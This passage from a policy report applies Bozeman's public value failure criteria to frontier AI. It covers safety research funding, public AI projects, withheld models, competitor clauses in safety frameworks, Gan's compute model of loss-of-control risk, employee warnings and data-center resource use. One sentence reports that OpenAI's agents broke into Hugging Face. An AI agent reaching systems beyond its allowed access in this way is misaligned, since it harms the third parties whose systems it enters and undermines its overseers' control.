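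The producer of a test pays the full cost of improving it but captures only a fraction of its value, which Esposito and Zhang call α. It keeps investing until α times the value of the next improvement to society equals the cost. Suppose that each batch of new questions costs $100,000, and that successive batches are worth $500,000, $300,000 and $150,000 to everyone who relies on the results. Society would want all three. A producer with an α of 0.3 would earn $150,000 from the first batch but only $90,000 from the second, so it would stop at one. (The numbers are invented.)

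That is underprovision without a scarcity of providers, since the producer exists and sells a test. The reverse can also happen. A school in a remote valley may cost more than the parents of its six children would pay, and an economist who counted only willingness to pay could judge it efficient to close the school. But if a society agrees that every child should have a teacher, closing it leaves the valley with a scarcity of providers.

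The market-failure argument fits safety research better than the public-value argument does. Companies, universities and governments all do some of this research, and the main complaint is that they do too little. The British-led Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it has more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That is a small sum for the industry, but while people agree that AI should be safe, they have not agreed on how much research a society should do.

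### Computing power and public AI

Researchers outside the companies also need computing power to run large models and to train their own. The House committee voted 29 to 0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The program has given American researchers access to computing power, data and tools since a pilot began in 2024. Obernolte sponsored the bill because he was concerned that "advanced AI research might only be done behind closed doors" at large companies.

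Much of the resource now depends on those companies. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, found that AI firms and other private organizations had donated most of what it offered. Amazon provided computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to models. They note that these arrangements are quick to set up but leave governments dependent on a few firms. Someone studying whether a company's chatbot misleads its users could lose the means to do so if the company ended its donation. Britain is accepting similar help. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million of model credits to its new biosecurity program, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

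Governments are also spending their own money. In its first AI strategy, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, committed £1.6 billion to AI between 2026 and 2030. The United States pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research while total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Most of this money will help scientists use AI, and it is unclear how much will go to independent study of frontier models.

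Some governments and nonprofits have built public AI, meaning models, computing power or data that are publicly funded, governed or owned, and that are run for general benefit.

| Project | Who runs it | Scale | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 European institutions | More than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers | Fully open models in many languages |
| Apertus | Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center | Up to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model | An open model with documented training data |
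| Public AI Inference Utility | A nonprofit | Donated computing power from several countries | Free use of public models, including Apertus |
| National AI Research Resource | The US National Science Foundation | A pilot, largely on donated resources | Computing power, data and tools for researchers |
| Empire AI | New York State and partner universities | More than $400 million in public and private money | A computing center in Buffalo for academic research |

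Ten million chip-hours is about what 1,100 chips would deliver running continuously for a year. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, and Meta reported about 31 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The chips differ, and the figure for a final run excludes earlier experiments, but OpenEuroLLM clearly has enough computing time to train a serious model by 2024 standards. Frontier training runs have grown a great deal since then.

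Tan, Vincent and colleagues favor public AI, but they call the quality of OpenEuroLLM's models so far "unremarkable" beside those of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) criticize the field as a whole more harshly. They say that spending $30 million on a public model or $500 million on a data center does not meaningfully compete with the leading companies, and that the result is publicly funded models that people do not use. They want middle-sized countries to pool their efforts in one company, much as European governments did to build airliners.

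Public projects do better with smaller, specialized models. LAION, a nonprofit that trained its models on public supercomputers in Europe, has a model connecting language and sound that people downloaded about 14 million times a month in early 2026, compared with 6 million for Meta's popular Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can therefore get open models to take apart from public suppliers, but they still need a company's permission or money to study the strongest models or to train one at that scale. Whether governments should pay to change that depends on what else the money could buy.

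Tan, Jackson and colleagues quote a 2021 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled seeking government funding before the company created its profit-making arm. He said there was no interest, though in a better-run country "this would be a public sector project." This is only his account, but if it is right, government missed a chance to supply frontier AI, and society still got it because private investors funded it.

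### Do a few people capture the benefits?

Bozeman's slides describe hoarding as the capture of "equity goods", which should be freely and equitably distributed, so the first part of the test is to decide whether frontier AI is such a good. In *Public Value Science*, a 2020 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Bozeman objects when a very unequal society withholds from many people the benefits of science that help assure a good life, such as an artificial retina that costs more than $100,000. He does not think that a good society must give everyone access to everything.

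Good evidence supports a shared value at that general level. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. American law has also extended some technologies to people the market served badly, as when Congress began lending money in 1936 to bring electricity to farms. No comparable law or long-held belief gives people a claim to the newest AI model. One can defend a narrower value, that AI's help with health, learning and ordinary work should reach most people who need it.

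By that standard the distribution of released models looks good. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, the great majority of whom paid nothing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent.

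Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make capture even harder. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes language models as "quasi-public goods" because many people can use one at once, but its owner can still exclude people. The paper rates five model families from 0 to 1 on "publicness", using data from 2022 to 2024. The two open-weight families, Llama (0.77) and Alibaba's Qwen (0.63), scored higher than Claude (0.54), Gemini (0.52) and ChatGPT (0.38). The order is fragile because the index averages three very different scores. Llama beat Qwen only on the capacity to serve users without congestion. ChatGPT lost points on the same measure partly because it has so many users, which is an odd reason to rate it as less public when most of them use it for free.

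Tan, Vincent and colleagues reply that "access is not governance". Users of free products may give up their data in exchange, and companies can withdraw what they give. Meta reportedly planned to make Llama 4 the last of its open family, though nobody can take back the Llama models that people have already downloaded. Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen coding tool in April 2026. Tan, Vincent and colleagues also point out that the best coding agents require an expensive subscription, and that using them through open tools can cost several times as much. These are good reasons not to take present access for granted, but they mostly concern control over AI, whereas hoarding concerns who benefits.

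### Models that companies keep to themselves

Falling prices are weak evidence about the newest models, because Epoch AI's figure tracks the price of a fixed level of performance and the best models keep improving. Open-weight models are some months behind the strongest public ones, and the companies have even stronger models that they have not released.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to organizations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Most people could not use the model, but anyone whose phone or computer received a repair benefited. A hospital with its own aging software that neither Apple nor Microsoft maintains benefited much less.

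Withholding something dangerous is not in itself hoarding. Since smallpox was eradicated, countries have kept the remaining stocks of the virus in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Few people think the laboratories are hoarding it. The virus has no benefit that everyone should share, and the World Health Organization oversees the laboratories' research on it.

A frontier model is a harder case because the same model might help with both a cyberattack and a cancer drug. If a company withholds the whole model to prevent the attack, it also withholds the help with the drug. Whether this is protection depends on what the company does with the model in the meantime, and on whether a narrower restriction would have worked, such as blocking dangerous requests or limiting access to vetted hospitals and laboratories. If a developer calls a model too dangerous to sell but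 uses it to speed up its own research, it keeps an advantage that safety only partly explains. The developer may still be right not to sell the model, because internal use exposes fewer people to misuse.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because safety work needs steady funding that volunteers and small organizations cannot provide. If a company finds a problem after releasing an open model, it also cannot correct the copies people have downloaded, as it could with a model it hosts.

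On the evidence so far, withholding the models is better described as protection than as hoarding. However, outsiders largely have to rely on the companies' own claims about the danger. A body that does not profit from the virus oversees smallpox research, whereas American AI developers decide for themselves what to withhold, for how long, and who gets an exception.

### Ownership and the reward for invention

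Even if nearly everyone can use AI, a small group may receive most of the money. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Anyone with savings can buy shares in Google's parent or in Meta, but Bozeman notes that about 45 percent of Americans own no stock. He argues that when innovation raises the value of established firms, the gains go to shareholders, while other people benefit indirectly or not at all.

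The natural objection is that large private gains are the normal reward for invention. Investors put billions into AI when its success was far from certain, and might not have done so without the hope of a large return. Inventors also usually keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the postwar United States had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. If AI follows that pattern, its owners could become extremely rich while everyone else combined gains many times more.

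This answers the charge that the profits themselves are hoarding, but it does not show that every way of earning them is acceptable. Societies usually attach conditions to the reward. A patent, for instance, protects an invention for about twenty years, after which anyone may copy it, and in exchange the inventor must publish how it works. AI companies rely more on secrecy, which has no time limit and requires no disclosure. Still, competition has so far pushed their prices down much faster than an expiring patent would. Bozeman and Sarewitz were troubled by a technology designed to take away something that poor farmers already had, not by the seed company earning money.

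Nordhaus's figure is an average for the past, and AI could turn out differently if it replaces workers on a large scale. That would be more a threat to subsistence than a question of who owns the companies. For now, concentrated ownership shows that a few people are positioned to capture an unusual share of the gains, but not that they have taken something others were entitled to.

### Progressive opportunity

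Falling prices do more for people who need a certain level of help than for people competing against someone with a better tool. A cheap model from last year may be enough to explain a medical diagnosis clearly. But if two students have AI tutors, both may learn more than their parents did, and the one with the stronger tutor may still take the university place that the other would have won on equal terms.

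Bozeman and Johnson's progressive opportunity criterion covers this second concern. They expect that giving people an equal ability to use their talents will usually require remedying structural inequalities, some of them deep in a country's history. So giving everyone the same free chatbot might not be enough, because people with poor schooling or without reliable internet would get less from it.

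Equal opportunity easily passes the first part of the test, at least in the United States, where civil rights and education laws have supported it for decades. Price and language could plausibly thwart it. The best agents require a subscription, and some models work poorly in some languages. According to Tan, Vincent and colleagues, Swedish researchers trained their own model, GPT-SW3, in response to ChatGPT's poor performance in Swedish and other Scandinavian languages. Speakers of languages with less written material and smaller research budgets would have more trouble doing the same.

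But other suppliers reduce both problems. Free versions keep improving, and public projects such as OpenEuroLLM and Singapore's SEA-LION concentrate on languages that companies have neglected. AI may even narrow some gaps, because a free tutor is worth most to a family that could not have hired one. To establish a failure, researchers would need to show that access to better AI causes people to pull ahead at school or work and stay ahead, which they cannot do with figures on prices and users.

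### Verdicts on scarcity and hoarding

The United States partly meets the criterion of scarcity of providers. The case is strongest for independent testing. Both parties support a public provider, but it has $10 million a year and no longer publishes its findings, and other testers need the companies' consent. The case is weaker for computing power, because researchers have some, although much of it is donated and little of it is enough for frontier work. Britain does not meet the criterion for testing because it funds an institute that does this work. Safety research does not meet the criterion in any particular country and is what economists call an underprovided public good.

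Frontier AI does not meet the criterion of benefit hoarding. Hundreds of millions of people use it for free, prices for a given level of performance are falling quickly, and open-weight models limit what any one company can keep to itself. Future hoarding is most likely to involve models kept for internal use. The criterion would be met if companies kept a widely useful model to themselves for years rather than months, after safer ways to share it had become available, and no competitor or public project offered anything close. Failure on the criterion of progressive opportunity remains unproven. There is a plausible mechanism, but little evidence yet that it is holding people back.

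## Short time horizons

Unlike benefit hoarding, which concerns who gains from a technology now, Bozeman's time-horizon criterion concerns how today's decisions affect people later. It applies when decision makers take a short view and a longer one would show that they are harming a public value. "Public values are long-run values," Bozeman wrote in his slides, so judging a decision by them requires looking far enough ahead.

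Researchers have applied the criterion to older fields. Logar (2011), in *Chemistry, Green Chemistry, and the Instrumental Valuation of Sustainability*, finds that conventional chemistry produced economic gains but also public value failures, partly because the field did not take a longer view. *Organizations, Policies, and the Roots of Public Value Failure* applies the criterion to for-profit colleges, which collect tuition from students who may not learn what the degree is worth until years later. Applying it to frontier AI is this report's inference from Bozeman's definition.

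### Speed, racing and discounting

An organization can move fast without having a short time horizon. Drug companies developed the first Covid-19 vaccines in under a year and still tested them on tens of thousands of volunteers. A city that puts off repairing a levee for twenty years has a short time horizon even though it is moving slowly.

A race externality is also different from a short time horizon. In the race model, a company that counts the whole loss from a catastrophe may still go ahead, because its own restraint would not stop its rivals. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the decision makers would choose differently if they looked further ahead. A city that had put off repairing its levee would repair it, but a racing company might change nothing, because it needs a binding agreement more than foresight.

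Economists use discounting to compare money at different dates. A dollar invested today will be worth more later, so a future loss counts for less than the same loss now. The loss's value today is its future amount divided by one plus the interest rate, once for every year until it happens. Over fifty years, this means dividing by about 29 at 7 percent and by about 2.7 at 2 percent.

| When a $1 trillion loss happens | Value today at 7 percent | Value today at 2 percent |
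|---|---|---|
| In 18 months | $903 billion | $971 billion |
| In 50 years | $34 billion | $372 billion |
| In 1,000 years | Far less than a cent | About $2,500 |

A $100 billion program that would prevent a loss in fifty years can be well worth the money at a discount rate of 2 percent but a waste at 7 percent. The White House budget office told agencies in 2003 to use 3 and 7 percent, changed to 2 percent in 2023, and returned to the older rates in 2025.

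### Why a public value account may reject both figures

The $34 billion figure makes sense if someone puts $34 billion into a fund that earns 7 percent for fifty years and then pays the people who suffer the loss. Usually nobody sets up the fund, and if the loss is a large number of deaths, the fund could not compensate for it anyway. Discounting also treats the claims of people in fifty years as smaller because they come later, but a person's right not to be poisoned does not depend on when they are born. Bozeman's slides similarly state that standard economic models have difficulty with goods oriented to future generations.

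Economists make a good case for discounting future benefits. Later generations will probably be richer, and money spent on a distant risk could do more for them elsewhere, for example in schools. Refusing to discount at all could mean asking people today to give up almost everything for the sake of a very long future.

A public value account can still use discounting if it first sets a limit on the harm and then discounts to find the cheapest way to stay within it. American law on nuclear waste works roughly like this. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency limited the radiation that people near a planned storage site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, could receive for up to a million years. Nobody could have derived that rule from a discounted sum, because at an annual discount rate of 2 percent, a trillion-dollar loss a thousand years from now is worth only about $2,500 today.

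For frontier AI, though, the choice of discount rate may hardly matter. Many developers expect the most dangerous systems within a few years, and the table shows that a loss 18 months away keeps at least 90 percent of its value at either rate. A high discount rate therefore cannot explain why companies would neglect a danger that close.

### The value at stake

The value to test is that people who make decisions about dangerous technologies should protect those who will live with the results. There is fairly good evidence that people agree on this. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 describes each generation as a trustee of the environment for the ones that follow, and the nuclear waste rules apply the same idea. Public concern about the pace of AI is more recent, but it also suggests agreement.

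Agreement on this value does not settle how fast AI should advance. Meyer (2011), in *The Public Values Failures of Climate Science in the US*, stresses that people can share a public value and still disagree deeply about how to achieve it or how to rank it against others. Most people want clean air, for example, but they disagree about power plants. The general value therefore passes the first part of the test, but no particular speed does.

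### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several frontier AI companies' safety frameworks let them relax their safeguards if a competitor moves first, which may contribute to short time horizons.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor. Under a looser provision in Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

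Anthropic's 2024 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without them, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training a model if the safeguards were not ready. It now promised to delay only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Atlas Daily summarized the change in its headline, *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

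The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for each company alone, because one company's safeguards offer little protection if a competitor lacks them. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, and each can truthfully say that it adds little to the risk. OpenAI's conditions would slow this weakening of safeguards, since they require its own to stay somewhat stronger than the competitor's.

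The clauses are therefore better evidence of a race than of short-term thinking, since their drafters were planning well ahead. They do show that a competitor's decision may lead a company to abandon its longer-term plans.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes an example of this pressure, a dispute in which the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude after the company had refused some uses on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

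### Bills that arrive every year

Financial commitments can also shorten a company's time horizon. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. The company has to keep growing quickly to meet these commitments, and it depends on new models for that growth. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing while convincing governments that they are cautious.

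These commitments make stopping expensive, but changing direction costs less. A company that has paid for chips can use them to study a worrying model instead of building the next one. Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool". It is then more useful to ask how a company should divide that pool, and what it loses by waiting to devote more of it to safety.

### Gan's model of dividing the computing power

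Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single laboratory that divides its computing power among three uses. Capability research makes stronger models, safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, and customers use the rest to run models. At "full speed" the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Gan's model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts, during which the laboratory's total computing power doubles every six months.

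The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the risk accumulates with time spent at a given level of capability, and some comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk proportionally, so earlier findings provide more protection.

A regulator who wants more safety research has to take the computing power from either customers or capability research. If it comes from customers, they lose some service now, but new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers get more time before each advance, but people are exposed to each model for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research ends. Moving one percentage point of computing power from capability research to safety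 delays that end by only about three days, while halving the capability share delays it by about four months.

The **funding threshold** determines which source is cheaper. It depends on how large a share of the chips customers could use once capability research ends. In Gan's baseline the threshold is 63.5 percent:

- If customers could use more than that, an early finish is worth a great deal to them, and they should pay for the extra safety research.
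- If they could use less, delay costs them little, and capability research should pay as well.

After the finish, customers' share would rise to 95 percent if they could use every freed chip and stay at 45 percent if they could use none. Gan finds that the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the regulator allows customers to lose about three times as much service, the threshold passes 100 percent, which means capability research should contribute whatever customers could use.

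It also exceeds 95 percent when a laboratory spends more than about 64 percent of its computing power on research. According to Anthropic's filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more included free users, internal use and some safety work, so the research share is uncertain. Taking the accounts at face value, Gan concludes that Anthropic should find the resources for extra safety research by slowing capability research, rather than by rationing customers further.

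### From 75 to 51 percent

In Gan's main comparison, the best plan in which only customers give something up puts more than a third of the computing power into safety research at the start and returns to the original 5 percent by the midpoint of capability development. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their service over the 18 months, equal to about two months of average service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the laboratory instead devotes a steady 14.8 percent to safety, customers lose the same amount but the probability falls only to 58 percent.

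If the starting probability is 25 percent, the best plan lowers it to 14 percent. These two results are really one. In Gan's model the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*),

where *H* is the total hazard over the period. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.39, and 51 percent to 0.71. A probability of 25 percent corresponds to 0.29, and 14 percent to 0.15. The plan cuts the hazard roughly in half in both cases.

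Gan assumes the starting probabilities of catastrophe, taking 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and using 25 percent as a lower case. Gan also assumes how effective safety research is, setting it so that a twelve-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research is less productive than that, spending on it reduces the risk by less. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when capability research does. In a test where the danger continues, a steady-share version of the plan leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan's results therefore support the conditional claim that, if safety research works roughly as assumed, doing it early is worth much more than doing it late. They are not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

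Short time horizons make safety research easy to put off, because its benefits come later and a new model brings in money now. OpenAI's record is one of the better pieces of evidence for this. In 2023 it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible within a year. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Competition may explain part of this too, but no rival forced OpenAI to choose the 20 percent figure or to abandon the team.

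Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing power in the one week of 2026 for which the company published an estimate. Gan's model can't show whether that is too little, because the laboratory in the model has no aims of its own and a regulator makes all the choices.

### The warnings from inside

The people who build frontier AI often take a longer view than their companies' release schedules suggest. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office put the number of signers above 1,300 (2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing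 the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

The statement's signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." They worry most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

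Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped write the statement. A skeptic could call it convenient, since it lets executives look responsible and leaves the next step to governments. But the signers also took a risk, because anyone can quote their warning back to them if they later oppose such tools.

Concern had grown by the fall. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a departing Anthropic researcher as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The researcher said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

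Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November report for Axios. She found that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Two dozen sources cannot establish how many employees hold these views, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the report suggests that some people in the companies are thinking about the longer term.

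### Do companies ever slow down?

AI companies sometimes do slow down for safety, which counts against the diagnosis of short time horizons. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes. Anthropic also says in its filing that it has delayed releases so that its safety measures could keep up.

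The pauses have been short, however. By September 1, OpenAI was saying it would soon release Astra broadly, with the most powerful cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers. Holding back a release also does not necessarily slow development. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model it called Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

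### Who else could take the longer view?

Governments are the obvious candidates to set the pace of AI development. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to suspend access to two Anthropic models for several weeks, and it held up the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Nolan notes that it did this with few rules and little transparency. Officials can temporarily stop a particular product, but they have no settled way to control the pace of development.

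In September six AI and chip companies joined a White House accord and promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord does not reserve computing power for safety research. The same month the legislators who had sponsored the main state laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They considered the question of how to protect the public even more urgent than before, which suggests they did not think their laws had answered it.

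Public bodies can be shortsighted too, even without pressure from competitors or shareholders. Meyer studied the US government's climate science program, which had spent more than $30 billion over about twenty years. Congress had asked for information that policymakers could readily use. In 1992 outside reviewers recommended that 4 to 5 percent of the budget go to research on the human side of climate change. Fifteen years later, that research was still getting only about 1.5 percent.

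The companies could also organize a joint slowdown, though antitrust law may limit what they can agree to. For now, nobody takes a longer view of the whole field's pace, and many of the people best placed to know have said so in writing.

### Investors who wait for years

One objection is that AI companies have unusually long horizons. Their investors accept years of losses in the hope of distant returns, and a company that signs contracts worth $895 billion is planning well beyond the next quarter. By comparison, many elected officials think no further than the next election.

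AI companies do take a long view of their investments, which rules out the crude diagnosis that greedy executives cannot see past the next earnings report. But a person can take a long view of one thing and a short view of another. A family with a thirty-year mortgage has planned decades ahead for its house, but the payments may leave it unable to take three months off work when someone falls ill. Similarly, a company that has bet on returns in the 2030s may find it harder to spend six months studying a model now. The criterion is whether decisions take account of long-run harm to a public value, and investors can be patient about returns without considering that harm.

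### The cost of waiting

The other objection is more serious, because delay also harms people. If AI helped researchers find a drug that saved 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would result in 50,000 more deaths.

Bostrom develops the argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will eventually die. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average but might live about 1,400 if superintelligence could stop aging. Building it would then increase life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe was above about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

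The result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only ten years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would drop to 20 percent. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who are alive now, which leaves out the later generations that the time-horizon criterion is meant to protect. Someone who gives those generations substantial weight will accept far less risk. The comparison with surgery also has a gap, since surgical patients consent and nobody has asked the world's population.

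Even so, Bostrom's argument limits what a longer view can justify. The interests of people who would die during a delay count too, and a long delay that taught researchers little would fail them without protecting anyone. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. That plan works only if someone is able to pause development, and "Pacing the Frontier" asked for that ability.

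### How far frontier AI meets the criterion

The United States partly meets the criterion. There is good evidence that Americans want decisions about dangerous technology to protect later generations, and no company or government now has the means to set the pace of frontier AI with those generations in mind. The evidence that short-term thinking causes this failure is weaker. Most of the evidence, including the competitor clauses and the staff warnings, describes people who see the danger but feel unable to act on it alone. They are caught in a race, and the remedy for a race is a rule that binds everyone. The abandoned OpenAI pledge looks more like short-term thinking, but one episode cannot establish a pattern.

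The European Union is in much the same position on this criterion, even though it can restrict particular models, because the companies that set the pace of development are mostly American and Chinese.

The diagnosis would be much stronger if governments built the tools the signers asked for and companies then refused to use them. It would also be stronger if internal records showed that a company with no rival close behind had delayed safety work only to meet a revenue target, even though its own staff considered the work necessary.

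## Conservation of resources that have no substitute

Even a company that plans far ahead can go wrong if it assumes that it can later replace, or pay for, whatever it uses up today. Bozeman's substitutability criterion addresses that assumption. In his slides, Bozeman says that people dealing with a distinctive and highly valued common resource should recognize what is distinctive about it, and should not treat it as replaceable or put it at risk because of "unsuitable indemnification". Indemnification is a promise to compensate people for losses, usually with money. A society can therefore fail by accepting a replacement that does not do the same job, or a payment that cannot make up for the loss. The applications to AI here are inferences from his definition and examples.

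### Wetlands and kidneys

Wetland restoration is an example of poor replacement. In the United States, a developer who fills a wetland often has to restore one elsewhere or buy credits from a "mitigation bank", a business that restores wetlands and sells the credits. George H. W. Bush promised "no net loss" of wetlands in 1988, and Bill Clinton repeated the promise four years later. Meyer argues that such promises are fair evidence of a public value even if the politicians were insincere, because anyone can judge a policy by the goal its makers announced.

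In practice, most trades are measured in acres. If a marsh that absorbs floodwater upstream of a town is replaced by one of the same size thirty miles away, the town loses that protection. Levrel (2017) found that regulation of mitigation banking in Florida worked better than critics often assume, but replacement wetlands seem to have moved farther from the damage, and it was unclear whether the state was achieving no net loss. *Environmental offsetting* reports that regulators overlook the flood control that a replacement on the same site would preserve.

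Selling a kidney is an example of unsuitable payment. American law lets people sell blood plasma, which the body replaces within days, but not a kidney, which never grows back. The ban is aimed at treating money as a substitute for the kidney rather than at the loss itself, since people may still give a kidney away.

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described three ways the law can protect a thing. Under a property rule, nobody may take it without the owner's consent, as with a house. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it and then pay a price that others have set. If it is inalienable, like a kidney, even its owner may not sell it. Mitigation banking gives a wetland little more than the protection of a liability rule, and Bozeman's criterion is largely about whether that is enough.

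### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists and ecologists have long argued about the same question for whole economies. Advocates of weak sustainability hold that a society may run down its natural resources if it builds up at least as much wealth of other kinds, such as machines, schools or savings. Norway follows this approach by putting its oil revenue into a fund that owns shares around the world. Advocates of strong sustainability hold that a society must maintain certain natural resources because other kinds of wealth cannot replace them. The economist Herman Daly often pointed out that more fishing boats do not help once the fish are gone.

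Weak sustainability requires that *K* + *N* not fall, where *K* is the value of the wealth people have made and *N* is the value of nature. Strong sustainability also requires that *N*, or at least the value of nature's critical parts, not fall.

Each view can be right about different resources. Norway's oil was valuable mainly for the energy and money it provided, and shares can replace the money. Nauru, a small Pacific island, also sold its main resource, phosphate, and saved much of the proceeds, but its government lost most of the savings. Mining also left most of the island's interior unusable, and the islanders could not buy that land back.

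Bozeman's criterion is closer to strong sustainability, though it covers only distinctive resources. An analyst can apply it by asking whether something else would do the same job for the same people, and whether those people could recover the original if the replacement disappointed them.

### Electricity and water for data centers

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. That was less than 2 percent of the world's electricity. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase.

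Most of the resources used to develop frontier AI are replaceable. Electricity from wind works as well as electricity from gas, and a country that needs more can build more plants. According to the IEA, planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support. Local shortages can raise household bills, but the shortages end when someone builds more capacity.

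Carbon dioxide does lasting damage, but it mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a ton avoided in India can cancel a ton emitted in Virginia. At today's average emissions per kilowatt-hour, generating 1,000 terawatt-hours would emit about 450 million tons, a little over 1 percent of the world's emissions from energy. Companies offset their share partly by buying certificates, each proving that someone generated a megawatt-hour of renewable power. A certificate makes up for emissions only if the buyer's money led someone to build a wind or solar farm that they would not have built anyway. Better accounting rules could stop companies from counting certificates that fail this test.

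The effect of using water depends on where it is taken. American data centers consumed an estimated 66 billion liters on site in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That is only a few percent of what the country's golf courses use. Google and Microsoft have promised that by 2030 they will put back more water than they consume, through projects such as restoring rivers and repairing leaky pipes. But restoring a river in one state does not refill a well in another, so these offsets can fail to replace water where it was taken.

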